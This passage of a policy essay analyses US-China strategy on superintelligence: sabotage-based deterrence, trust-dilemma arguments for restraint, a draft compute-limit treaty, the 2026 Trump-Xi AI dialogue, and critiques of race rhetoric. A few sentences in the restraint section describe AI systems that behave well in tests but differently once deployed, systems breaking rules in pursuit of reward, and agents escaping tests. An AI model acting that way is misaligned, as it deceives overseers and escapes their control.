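The two sides disagree about how much time states would have to respond to a recursion. Arnold and Abecassis think it could outrun any response, and Arnold cites Bostrom's scenario of a takeoff within minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years. If a recursion proved too quick, they would use inspections to enforce an earlier line. Abecassis had already argued that this is circular, because a state is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections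 it can't tell when to carry out the threat. He thinks the state could avoid this problem only by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, which would look a lot like blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. That is true, but under MAIM governments would keep attacks ready and make that readiness known, so a misreading could do more damage. Michael Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND, the American research institute, feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr repeated the phrase in early 2026 in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

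### Whether the threat is believable

A threat is credible if the state can carry it out and seems willing to. Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project down. Developers watch training closely and can go back to an earlier saved version, and a cyberattack is unlikely to reach all the hardware before somebody switches it off. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China usually sabotage each other and both continue more slowly. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

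Hendrycks and Khoja have a stronger case than these objections suggest. They say a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A delay that long could wipe out the current American lead, so it could spoil a bid for dominance without being permanent. The war games also end in a slower approach to superintelligence, which the paper partly advocates, although nobody in the games has been deterred.

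Willingness to sabotage is harder to establish. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that other threats could deter the sabotage itself, citing the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Beijing might well prefer some risk of American domination to some risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American policy to show that vague threats work. If it deters China from attacking the power grid, it may also deter attacks on American data centres.

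Wildeford and Delaney also list ways in which MAIM falls short of nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, its origin is usually clear, and the victim can be fairly sure of hitting back. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison misses the point because MAIM relies on stopping a project beforehand, not on retaliation. They also say it doesn't matter who carried out the sabotage, since the prospect of losing the project is a deterrent no matter who is responsible. That argument works for the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. Higher up, a state that wants concessions has to make clear who is threatening whom, and an anonymous attack during a crisis could lead the victim to retaliate against the wrong country.

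The RAND critics raised another objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose if a rival wrecked it, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because it could push a determined state towards less risky methods or make it spend money on defences instead of research. If the state still continued, others would know its intentions and could consider stronger measures. But those measures extend the punishment beyond the AI project and carry the greatest risk of war.

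### What a state gets for holding back

A threat deters a state only if the state expects to avoid the threatened harm by complying. China would have to believe that if it avoided a recursion, the United States would also avoid one and would leave Chinese data centres alone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) draws on the political scientist Robert Powell's account of war as a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to abuse its future power, but nothing will force it to keep that promise later, so a weaker rival may prefer to fight now.

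MAIM is meant to avoid this problem by leaving both sides' projects vulnerable to sabotage, so that neither has to trust the other's promises about the distant future. Hendrycks and Khoja see it as a route to cooperation because, they argue, wary governments won't agree to stop unless they can detect cheating and end it. They also reject the RAND critics' charge that threatening sabotage is coercive. They see the state seeking total dominance as the aggressor and sabotage as self-defence. They expect opinion to change as more officials understand what superintelligence could do.

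Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage such projects, would require a large change in how governments view these attacks. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments treat training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage. A state that accepts MAIM also gets no guarantee that its rival will sabotage only dangerous projects. Sabotaging an ordinary commercial model would help the saboteur's own companies, and the saboteur could always say that the model had looked threatening. Inspections would reduce that temptation but wouldn't remove it.

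### When a state might actually attack

MAIM assumes that a state facing domination would eventually use force. In 2025, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash examined this assumption in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They built a framework of the variables that push states towards preventive war and applied it to the development of artificial general intelligence. In a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms.

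A simple calculation shows why it might be low and what could raise it. Let *q* be the chance, in a government's estimate, that a rival's project will end in its own subjugation or destruction. Let *s* be the chance that a strike would prevent this, and *w* the chance that the strike would start a nuclear war. If the government thinks both disasters equally bad, striking makes sense only when

*s* × *q* > *w*.

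If a strike has an even chance of working, it halves the danger. A government that puts the danger at 10 per cent should therefore attack only if the risk of nuclear war is below 5 per cent, while one that puts it at 60 per cent would accept a risk of up to 30 per cent. Few leaders would expect the risk to be below 5 per cent if they bombed a nuclear power's most valuable laboratories. These limits also assume that the two disasters are equally bad, and many leaders would think nuclear war worse and so accept less risk. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s but held back, even though China had no bomb to retaliate with.

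In this calculation, leaders' beliefs matter as much as the technology. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, noted in its discussion of the RAND paper that this creates a problem for anyone who advises governments. Officials need to know if AI could transform the balance of power, but convincing them that it could may make war more likely. MAIM's supporters want both governments to take the prospect of superintelligence very seriously, which would raise *q*. They hope that talks and inspections will lower it again before anybody acts on it.

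Burdette and Demelash also found that a state would be more likely to launch a preventive attack to keep a monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to prevent one. In MAIM's central case, by contrast, the state that is behind attacks the leader. A state that already had such AI might have better weapons and less fear of retaliation, and it would know that the technology could be built. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the greater danger comes after one side has won, when the loser may no longer be able to make any threats.

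### Rival proposals and the politics of 2026

Mazarr instead expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so no single moment would let one state seize control. He therefore proposes an alternative in which Washington and Beijing promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States keeps investing, improves its intelligence on China and protects its own systems. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also put resilience first in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and they want to deter conflict without slowing American progress.

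Both RAND proposals would harden the data centres that MAIM would leave exposed. Each side can cite the Cold War, when the superpowers left their cities open to attack but carefully protected the missiles they would use to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues treat data centres like the cities, while Mazarr treats them like the missiles. If progress is gradual, Mazarr's plan is safer because it gives nobody a reason to attack first. If a recursion could turn a lead of months into domination, a well-protected data centre is what a rival would fear most, and a promise not to attack it would be hard to keep.

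In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. Stokes recommended an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing artificial general intelligence, and preparations to steal the technology if China got there first. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, presented this as a call to start drills, but Stokes was more careful. The French technology site Developpez.com quotes his warning that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, and he denies in the report that artificial general intelligence would automatically bring dominance.

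Stokes's plan includes only half of MAIM, because it considers how America might stop China but doesn't ask America to leave its own projects open to Chinese sabotage. A Chinese reader would have little reason to see it as mutual, and the portal China.com (2026) ran the story under the words "extremely reckless". Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during an ordinary war. The attacks showed that data centres are vulnerable, but Iran wasn't attacking a nuclear power's homeland to stop it from building superintelligence.

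No government has publicly adopted MAIM. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither the United States nor China seemed to think in these terms. American officials assumed they could stay ahead, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw the contest as gradual, with no moment of defeat approaching. Each country may well have spies in the other's laboratories already, but secret sabotage can't deter a government that doesn't know what would provoke it. The two governments would have to tell each other what would, and in May 2026 Trump and Xi did at least instruct their officials to set up a channel for talks on AI.

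## The case for agreed restraint, and what Washington and Beijing have agreed

Supporters of a deal with China want both governments to hold back from building superintelligence, with each able to check that the other is complying. They don't have to assume that the two countries trust each other, or that advocates of a race overestimate how powerful superintelligence would be. Their best-known argument starts from most of the same premises as the case for racing, but concludes that both countries should hold back.

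### Why a race might defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is a reply to Aschenbrenner, Amodei and the congressional commission that had called for a Manhattan Project for AI. Katzke and Futerman begin by accepting, for the sake of argument, two assumptions that they think anyone must make to justify a race.

One assumption is that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. That would require a sudden leap in AI ability, because if progress were gradual, other countries could keep up or stop the leading country. The new AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, or the losing country could still threaten to retaliate. The other assumption is that governments understand the advantage superintelligence would bring and care most about their own survival. A government that didn't see what superintelligence could do would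 have no reason to race for it.

If both assumptions are true, China would have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this. China might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. The United States might keep the project secret, but the electricity, chips and researchers would be hard to hide, and even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be very close, and the United States would not have the spare months Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety.

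Better security might stop Chinese spies from stealing the work and erasing the American lead, but China would then have more reason to use force. As evidence, the authors cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries that were behind regularly attacked the leader. The results of war games depend a lot on their rules and players, and the ones Abecassis described usually ended less violently.

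Katzke and Futerman also argue that loss of control must be more dangerous if the case for racing is correct, though they don't estimate how likely it is. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be a disaster if it stopped obeying its makers. If it improved fast enough to give one country a decisive lead, researchers would have very little time to work out how to control it, and a race would draw people and money away from that work.

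The last danger they describe is that a country might win the race, keep control of its AI and still lose its democracy. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. So an American victory might not protect what Aschenbrenner and Amodei wanted it to protect.

### How much trust the argument needs

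From these dangers the authors conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. Their illustration gives a state 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. (The table in the paper lists the column player's payoff first, which is the reverse of the usual order.) If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is at least as good as racing when

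10*p* ≥ 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* ≥ 1/9.

With these numbers, a government should hold back even if it thinks there is only an 11 or 12 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be "far from perfect" and still good enough.

But another example in the same paper points the other way. Suppose American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they think a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as an uncontrolled one, they will build their own, because 10 per cent is less than 20. They would hold back only if inspections made them more than 90 per cent sure that China wasn't building one.

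The answers differ so much because the examples make different assumptions about racing. In the table, racing against a rival that is also racing is almost as bad as being left behind, so a state loses little if it trusts its rival and is wrong. In the other example, racing removes the Chinese threat completely, and the only remaining danger is loss of control, because the example leaves out war. If there were also a 30 per cent chance that an American project would start a nuclear war, the chance of avoiding both disasters would be 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent. Racing would then carry a 37 per cent risk of disaster, and the Americans should hold back if they thought a Chinese project was less likely than that.

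So the strength of the argument depends on the estimated likelihood of war and loss of control. Katzke and Futerman usefully show that a believer in decisive advantage ought to take both dangers seriously, but they don't show how large the dangers are. Someone who thinks both are unlikely can accept every step of their reasoning and still want to race.

### Losing the race, fighting over it, or losing control

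Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that superintelligence would bring dominance. They note that some analysts expect countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence, or expect spies to erase any lead. But the race could still be dangerous, because governments might act on the fear of a decisive advantage even if that fear was mistaken.

They warn that the less careful country may win a race, because making AI safe takes extra time. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If any one of these projects could cause a catastrophe, the least cautious would decide the outcome for everyone. That is a problem for any agreement limited to Washington and Beijing, although few of the projects could afford the compute that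 frontier models now need.

They add that governments short of time in a crisis may feel they have to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep a person involved, but a weaker state that was losing ground might still be tempted to automate these decisions. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system for automating launch decisions. A country could also enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already crippled its defences.

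On loss of control, Rendall and colleagues argue that training rewards an AI for what it does without showing why it does it, so a system that behaves well in tests may behave differently once people rely on it. Forty per cent of the AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The incidents of summer 2026, such as the Hugging Face break-in, are stronger evidence than the survey because existing systems broke rules in pursuit of a reward. They don't show that a more capable system would try to take power, but they make it harder to assume that companies would notice the problem in time.

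Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful than Katzke and Futerman about a treaty. They expect algorithms to improve until somebody can build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so a moratorium would only delay it. They have more confidence in joint safety research, and think even a country working alone could help by publishing its findings. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want Soviet weapons to go off by accident either. AI safety research is harder to share selectively, because some methods that make a model more obedient also make it more useful to an army.

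### Would leaders see the danger and keep a bargain?

Katzke and Futerman assume that governments are well informed. But leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues expect many to do, will have little interest in restraint.

A leader who believes in the prize for winning the AI race but not in the dangers could be worse than one who knows of neither. Such a leader is in a prisoner's dilemma, and inspections won't persuade them to hold back. President Trump's public statements, including that whoever wins AI wins, fit this description fairly well, though he has also agreed to talks on AI risks. If Xi agrees with the Chinese experts who see the contest as gradual, China has little reason to attack an American project, but also little reason to give up much for a ban.

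Katzke and Futerman argue that a rational government would have no reason to cheat on an agreement, because racing is so dangerous. But part of the danger is that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. If Chinese or American researchers came to believe they could control one, their government would expect to gain more from racing while its rival held back, and might break the agreement just when safety research was going well. The risk of war would still discourage it, but only if it expected its rival to find out. An agreement would therefore need a plan for what happens when the technology gets safer, such as a joint decision to resume development.

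Katzke and Futerman also expect cheating to be easy to detect. They cite the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when inspectors can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and when the technology isn't spread throughout the economy. Otherwise inspectors either miss violations or learn too many secrets. Katzke and Futerman therefore concede that a treaty covering all AI would probably fail. They think one covering only superintelligence could work, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres and would be separate from ordinary business.

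That looked more plausible in 2024 than it does now. The companies that sell frontier models also use them to help build the next ones, so a project that led to superintelligence might look to outsiders like a successful software business. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were, which makes technical verification much harder.

### A draft treaty with numbers in it

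In November 2025, Abecassis and other researchers at MIRI published one of the most detailed proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of more capable general AI until it could continue safely. People could keep using existing models.

The draft's main limit is on the total number of computing operations used to train a model. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would be legal but monitored. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023, so the limit for new models is about one-twentieth of what GPT-4 required.

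The draft also limits where chips can be. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it at a registered site, where inspectors could monitor it. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a cheat ran 16 of them at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, reaching 10²⁴ operations would take

10²⁴ / (16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

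or about five years. An unregistered cluster of the permitted size could reach the lower limit of 10²² in 18 days, but it couldn't realistically break the ban on its own. Someone could still try to link many small clusters together, or find an algorithm that needed far less compute. For that reason the authors would also ban research that makes training much more efficient or that would make the agreement harder to check. This is probably the hardest part to accept, because it would make some ordinary computer science illegal, and a few people with a whiteboard are much harder to find than a data centre.

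A new technical body would track chips, carry out inspections and recommend changes to the limits. Member countries would enforce the limits themselves. They could start with measures such as trade restrictions and, if those failed, go as far as sabotaging or physically disabling a dangerous project, even in a country that had never signed. Katzke and Futerman expected very little enforcement to be necessary, because they thought fear of a conflict would be enough. The MIRI draft is closer to MAIM, but both sides would agree on the line in advance, and a state would cross it long before it had automated its AI research. That answers much of Abecassis's own criticism of MAIM, but not the objection that few countries would bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed state.

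The two leading members would also give up different things. The United States has far more compute, so a ban on large training runs would take away more of its advantage. China would have to accept inspectors, and its models would be frozen slightly behind in quality. An American who expects a lasting lead would see this as a bad trade, but someone who thinks the lead is only a few months and that nobody can control what comes next would think the United States was giving up little. MIRI's researchers admit that governments don't have the political will to sign such an agreement.

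### From Lima to Washington

The two governments have agreed to much less. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for the first formal talks on AI, but produced no joint statement. At a summit in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this commitment, but it included no way to verify compliance and did not cover other weapons or the use of AI to warn and advise the people who make the decision.

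Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists on American and Chinese technology, called the promise of the new channels for talks uncertain. In July, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said Beijing was willing to carry out what the leaders had agreed on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026).

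The first talks took place in New York in September, during trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported them on 24 September. According to the state broadcaster CCTV, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the discussion. China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism, which is consistent with the Geneva talks having taken place two years earlier.

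At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises the White House's account, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese one. The two accounts match on the main points but use different terms for the technology.

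| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| **Subject** | Risks and benefits of "SI" | Risks and benefits of AI |
| **Next meeting** | By November | In November |
| **Incidents** | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| **Terminology** | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention of this |

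Readers could take the White House's wording to mean talks about limits on AI far more capable than people, but Trump uses the term for AI in general. Xinhua uses the ordinary term, which avoids that confusion but also leaves some doubt about whether Beijing accepted Trump's term.

Neither version defined an incident. Berkowitz noted that it wasn't clear what would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital, the American government would presumably have to call. But it might prefer to keep quiet about agents that escaped from a test and did no damage in China, even though a Chinese safety researcher would want to know about them.

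CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two sides would also speed up work on military crisis communications. It described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

Trump agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already told the United Nations Security Council that the United States would not accept any attempt by international bodies to govern AI. A bilateral deal with Beijing wouldn't contradict that position, but an agreement with its own inspectors, like the one MIRI proposes, almost certainly would.

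### What the November talks were meant to do

Beijing seems to have had more specific plans for the next session. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to CCTV that often signals official thinking, quoted someone involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been short in September, so the two sides would take up specific issues in November. The account's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists three possible subjects. The governments could agree on how to classify risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. They could settle which incidents a country must report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen if it didn't. They could also bring more countries into the discussion.

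The proposal on incidents comes closest to what supporters of an agreement want, because under it breaking a promise would have consequences. But it was made in a social media post, which commits nobody, and a government can ask for strict reporting rules knowing that most incidents so far have happened at American companies. Yuyuan Tantian also quoted a California state senator, Jerry McNerney, who expected the federal government to move slowly and suggested California could go first in building trust and a framework.

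Beijing Daily reported that on 8 October a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would hold its first meeting and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested that the journalist ask the department in charge.

Bessent set out the American agenda in a speech on 10 November, covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the two countries would keep competing but needed to reduce shared risks and avoid misunderstandings. He expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in control of them. He also repeated that each side would have a direct channel for warning the other of serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)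 noted that public statements still didn't say who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning.

Both agendas cover incidents. Bessent's agenda is mainly an exchange of information, while the one in the Chinese account includes shared definitions and some penalty for not reporting. Neither mentions a limit on how powerful an AI system may be.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a warm meeting in the same week that the United States announced new chip restrictions. Trump told Xi that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem".

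The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had reached an understanding on military AI, which he counted among the major achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in three slightly different ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
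- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

Only the first reading would cover every military decision. It would apply to a drone that picks and attacks a single truck on its own, so it would restrict weapons that both countries want. The other two would allow that drone as long as its attack wasn't "major". They would also allow an officer to order an operation and then let AI choose thousands of targets, because a person would have been involved in launching it. Under these narrower readings, neither country would need to change much of what it does now. Even the first reading requires only that a human be "involved", which could mean studying each strike or approving a list of several hundred.

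On 28 November, Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Beijing's account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed to draw up an action plan for what it called a relationship of strategic stability. Xinhua's Russian-language report adds that Xi said the two countries should increase contact and coordination, prevent the risks of AI, and make sure that it always stays under human control. This is consistent with what Bessent described, but Xi was saying what both countries should do, not announcing a joint commitment about military operations. The detailed claim rests on Bessent, who had just come home from the summit and wanted people to see it as a success. In 2024, by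 contrast, both governments published the commitment on nuclear weapons.

It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting would "advance" the dialogue, which didn't necessarily mean holding a session. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, the Chinese magazine Caixin published an essay by Gilad Abiri on what the two countries should discuss next. The photo caption still described the next round as set for November, so Caixin evidently didn't count the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen as that round. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December, so the dialogue has probably met only once, in New York, as part of the trade talks. Officials could have met privately, but a secret meeting would do little to convince outsiders that the talks were making progress.

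### How far this is from agreed restraint

Katzke and Futerman want each government to believe that the other is holding back. Nothing agreed so far gives either a reason to believe that, because neither has promised to hold back from anything except, on Bessent's account, fully autonomous major operations. A channel for incidents helps with a different problem. If a Chinese model attacked an American power company by mistake, a quick call might stop Washington from treating the attack as an act of war. The channel would usefully lower one of the risks that Rendall and colleagues describe, but both countries could use it faithfully and still race as fast as they liked.

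Exchanging testing methods might do more in the long run. If American and Chinese researchers ran the same tests and saw the same worrying behaviour, their leaders would find it harder to dismiss loss of control as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues want this kind of cooperation, which doesn't require either country to give up its lead. Abiri would also have the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such rules would be far weaker than MIRI's, but both countries could apply them at home without foreign inspectors.

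Bessent doesn't see the talks as a step towards slowing down. In the same interview he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Many supporters of an American lead could accept everything the two governments have agreed, since it requires the United States to give up almost nothing. For the same reason, it is little evidence of whether either country would accept a real limit.

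Bessent and He handle AI alongside tariffs and farm exports, which may also affect the AI talks. Bessent has the president's attention, and regular trade talks give the two sides a reason to keep meeting. But a quarrel over trade could easily stop the discussion of AI too. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they will probably have to decide whether to extend it.

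## The case that race talk itself is the danger

Supporters of a lead, of deterrence and of a treaty all accept, at least for the sake of argument, that the United States and China could race for superintelligence. Other writers think this picture is mostly wrong and that repeating it could help start such a race.

The argument goes back to *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), in which Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh considered the risks of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and that conflict would become more likely, and they looked for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

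Arbel and Tokson (2026), two American law professors, made a similar case in May in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. The next month, Cambridge University published *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), an anthology with essays by economists, former officials and a historian of war.

These writers argue that AI is not a single prize with a finish line, that China has not been trying to reach superintelligence first, and that saying it has could lead it to start. A reader can accept any of these claims without the others. For example, the first would be true and the second false if Beijing were racing hard for a prize that doesn't exist.

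### A race without a finish line

Arbel and Tokson start from the Trump administration's comparison of AI with the space race. That contest had an obvious end, when Americans landed on the Moon. They argue that in AI, each country will keep adding capabilities and the other will soon catch up. The leader could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson think officials who want that should say so openly instead of talking about winning a race.

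Arbel and Tokson also argue that when the leading country moves faster, it can help the country behind. OpenAI revealed little about its methods when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson admit that some technological leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced lithography. Those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, while AI research spreads through papers, public access to models and employees who change jobs.

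Verity Harding, who directs the Cambridge project and was DeepMind's first global head of policy, agrees that there is no finish line. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she still recommends the space race as a model, because the two superpowers agreed on rules for space while competing there.

One essay from the anthology, the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), compares AI to electricity. It suggests that the idea of a race seems natural because the leading AI companies really are in something close to a zero-sum fight for market share, and people imagine countries in the same position. It adds that the race metaphor harms countries such as Britain by making AI policy look like a choice between Washington and Beijing. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute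 oiip, also says that most countries can get good enough AI without building frontier models. But it treats frontier models and compute as decisive in the struggle for global hegemony, so it rejects the race only for countries that aren't leading it.

The argument is most convincing for ordinary commercial and military AI. It is weaker for superintelligence, because an AI that rapidly improved itself might give its owner something close to a final victory. Arbel and Tokson answer that returns to research usually diminish, and that shortages of hardware and electricity would slow even an AI that could redesign itself. They may be right, but criticising the race metaphor can't settle a forecast about the technology.

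They also call a rush to build superintelligence "a race toward a brick wall", because nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe. This implies that the winner would lose too. The AI researcher Katja Grace makes the point more directly in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), where she says it isn't clear that going fast is good even for a country that cares only about itself. If so, the rivalry is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

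### What China seems to want

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, write in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that artificial general intelligence is close. These advisers see today's methods as promising but probably not enough to reach it. The government mainly wants companies to adopt AI so that the economy depends less on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They think the race to artificial general intelligence is real but is between American companies.

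Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* covers the evidence up to May 2026. It draws heavily on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it doesn't independently confirm his view, but the official documents it describes are useful evidence:

- The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for AI, contains no reference to artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.
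- The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".
- China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

The Chinese government also hasn't gathered the country's compute in one place, which a state project on this scale would probably require. Some leading Chinese scientists, including Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao, think true general intelligence needs a body that can act in the physical world, so they would not expect larger language models to achieve it.

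Chinese companies also spend much less than American ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts Alibaba's planned AI investment at slightly more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, and the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. These figures are weaker evidence than the documents, because spending depends on what China can do as well as what it wants. A government that badly wanted superintelligence but couldn't buy enough chips might also promote efficient models and cheap applications.

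Chan doubts that Beijing is aiming for artificial general intelligence, but told Congress that DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about achieving it. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report whose headline said that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

China's leaders also use competitive language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a "strategic technology" and that officials should master advanced chips and basic software. In 2018 Xi had told them to take the high ground in core AI technologies. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in *People's Daily* in February 2025 that AI was a "strategic commanding height" in the competition between major powers.

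Abiri concludes that party leaders see AI as a zero-sum contest for national survival, but his quotations do not justify a claim that strong. They show that the government wants to be powerful and to stop depending on foreign technology. None of them is about reaching superintelligence before the Americans, and in the same April speech Xi warned of unprecedented risks from AI. Abiri himself notes that outsiders have to infer Beijing's intentions from public statements and rule changes, because its internal debates are closed.

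The critics have fairly good evidence that China had not made superintelligence a national goal by the spring of 2026. A secret project is possible, though it would need a lot of hardware that China is short of. The evidence doesn't show that China has stayed out of AI competition, and most critics don't claim it has.

The evidence from the Chinese documents may also matter less than Arbel and Tokson hope. If AI knowledge spreads as quickly as they believe, China could build a superintelligence soon after the Americans without having planned to. An American official could therefore accept everything in the documents and still worry about a rival only a few months behind. The documents do suggest that Beijing would not necessarily see an American slowdown as a chance to seize a decisive advantage.

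### How the race became an argument against regulation

Abiri is more interested in what people use the race metaphor for than in whether it is accurate. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead in AI. He finds it on both sides of the Pacific, but most of his examples are American.

In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" and said the United States should beat China through innovation instead of burdening developers with European-style rules. That month the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters defended as necessary to avoid losing to China, but it never became law. OpenAI argued in its comments on the administration's AI Action Plan that a patchwork of state rules could weaken America's leadership. The publication Transformer counted more than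 30 mentions of China in those comments and found that OpenAI used the rivalry to support all its proposals, including looser copyright rules for training data.

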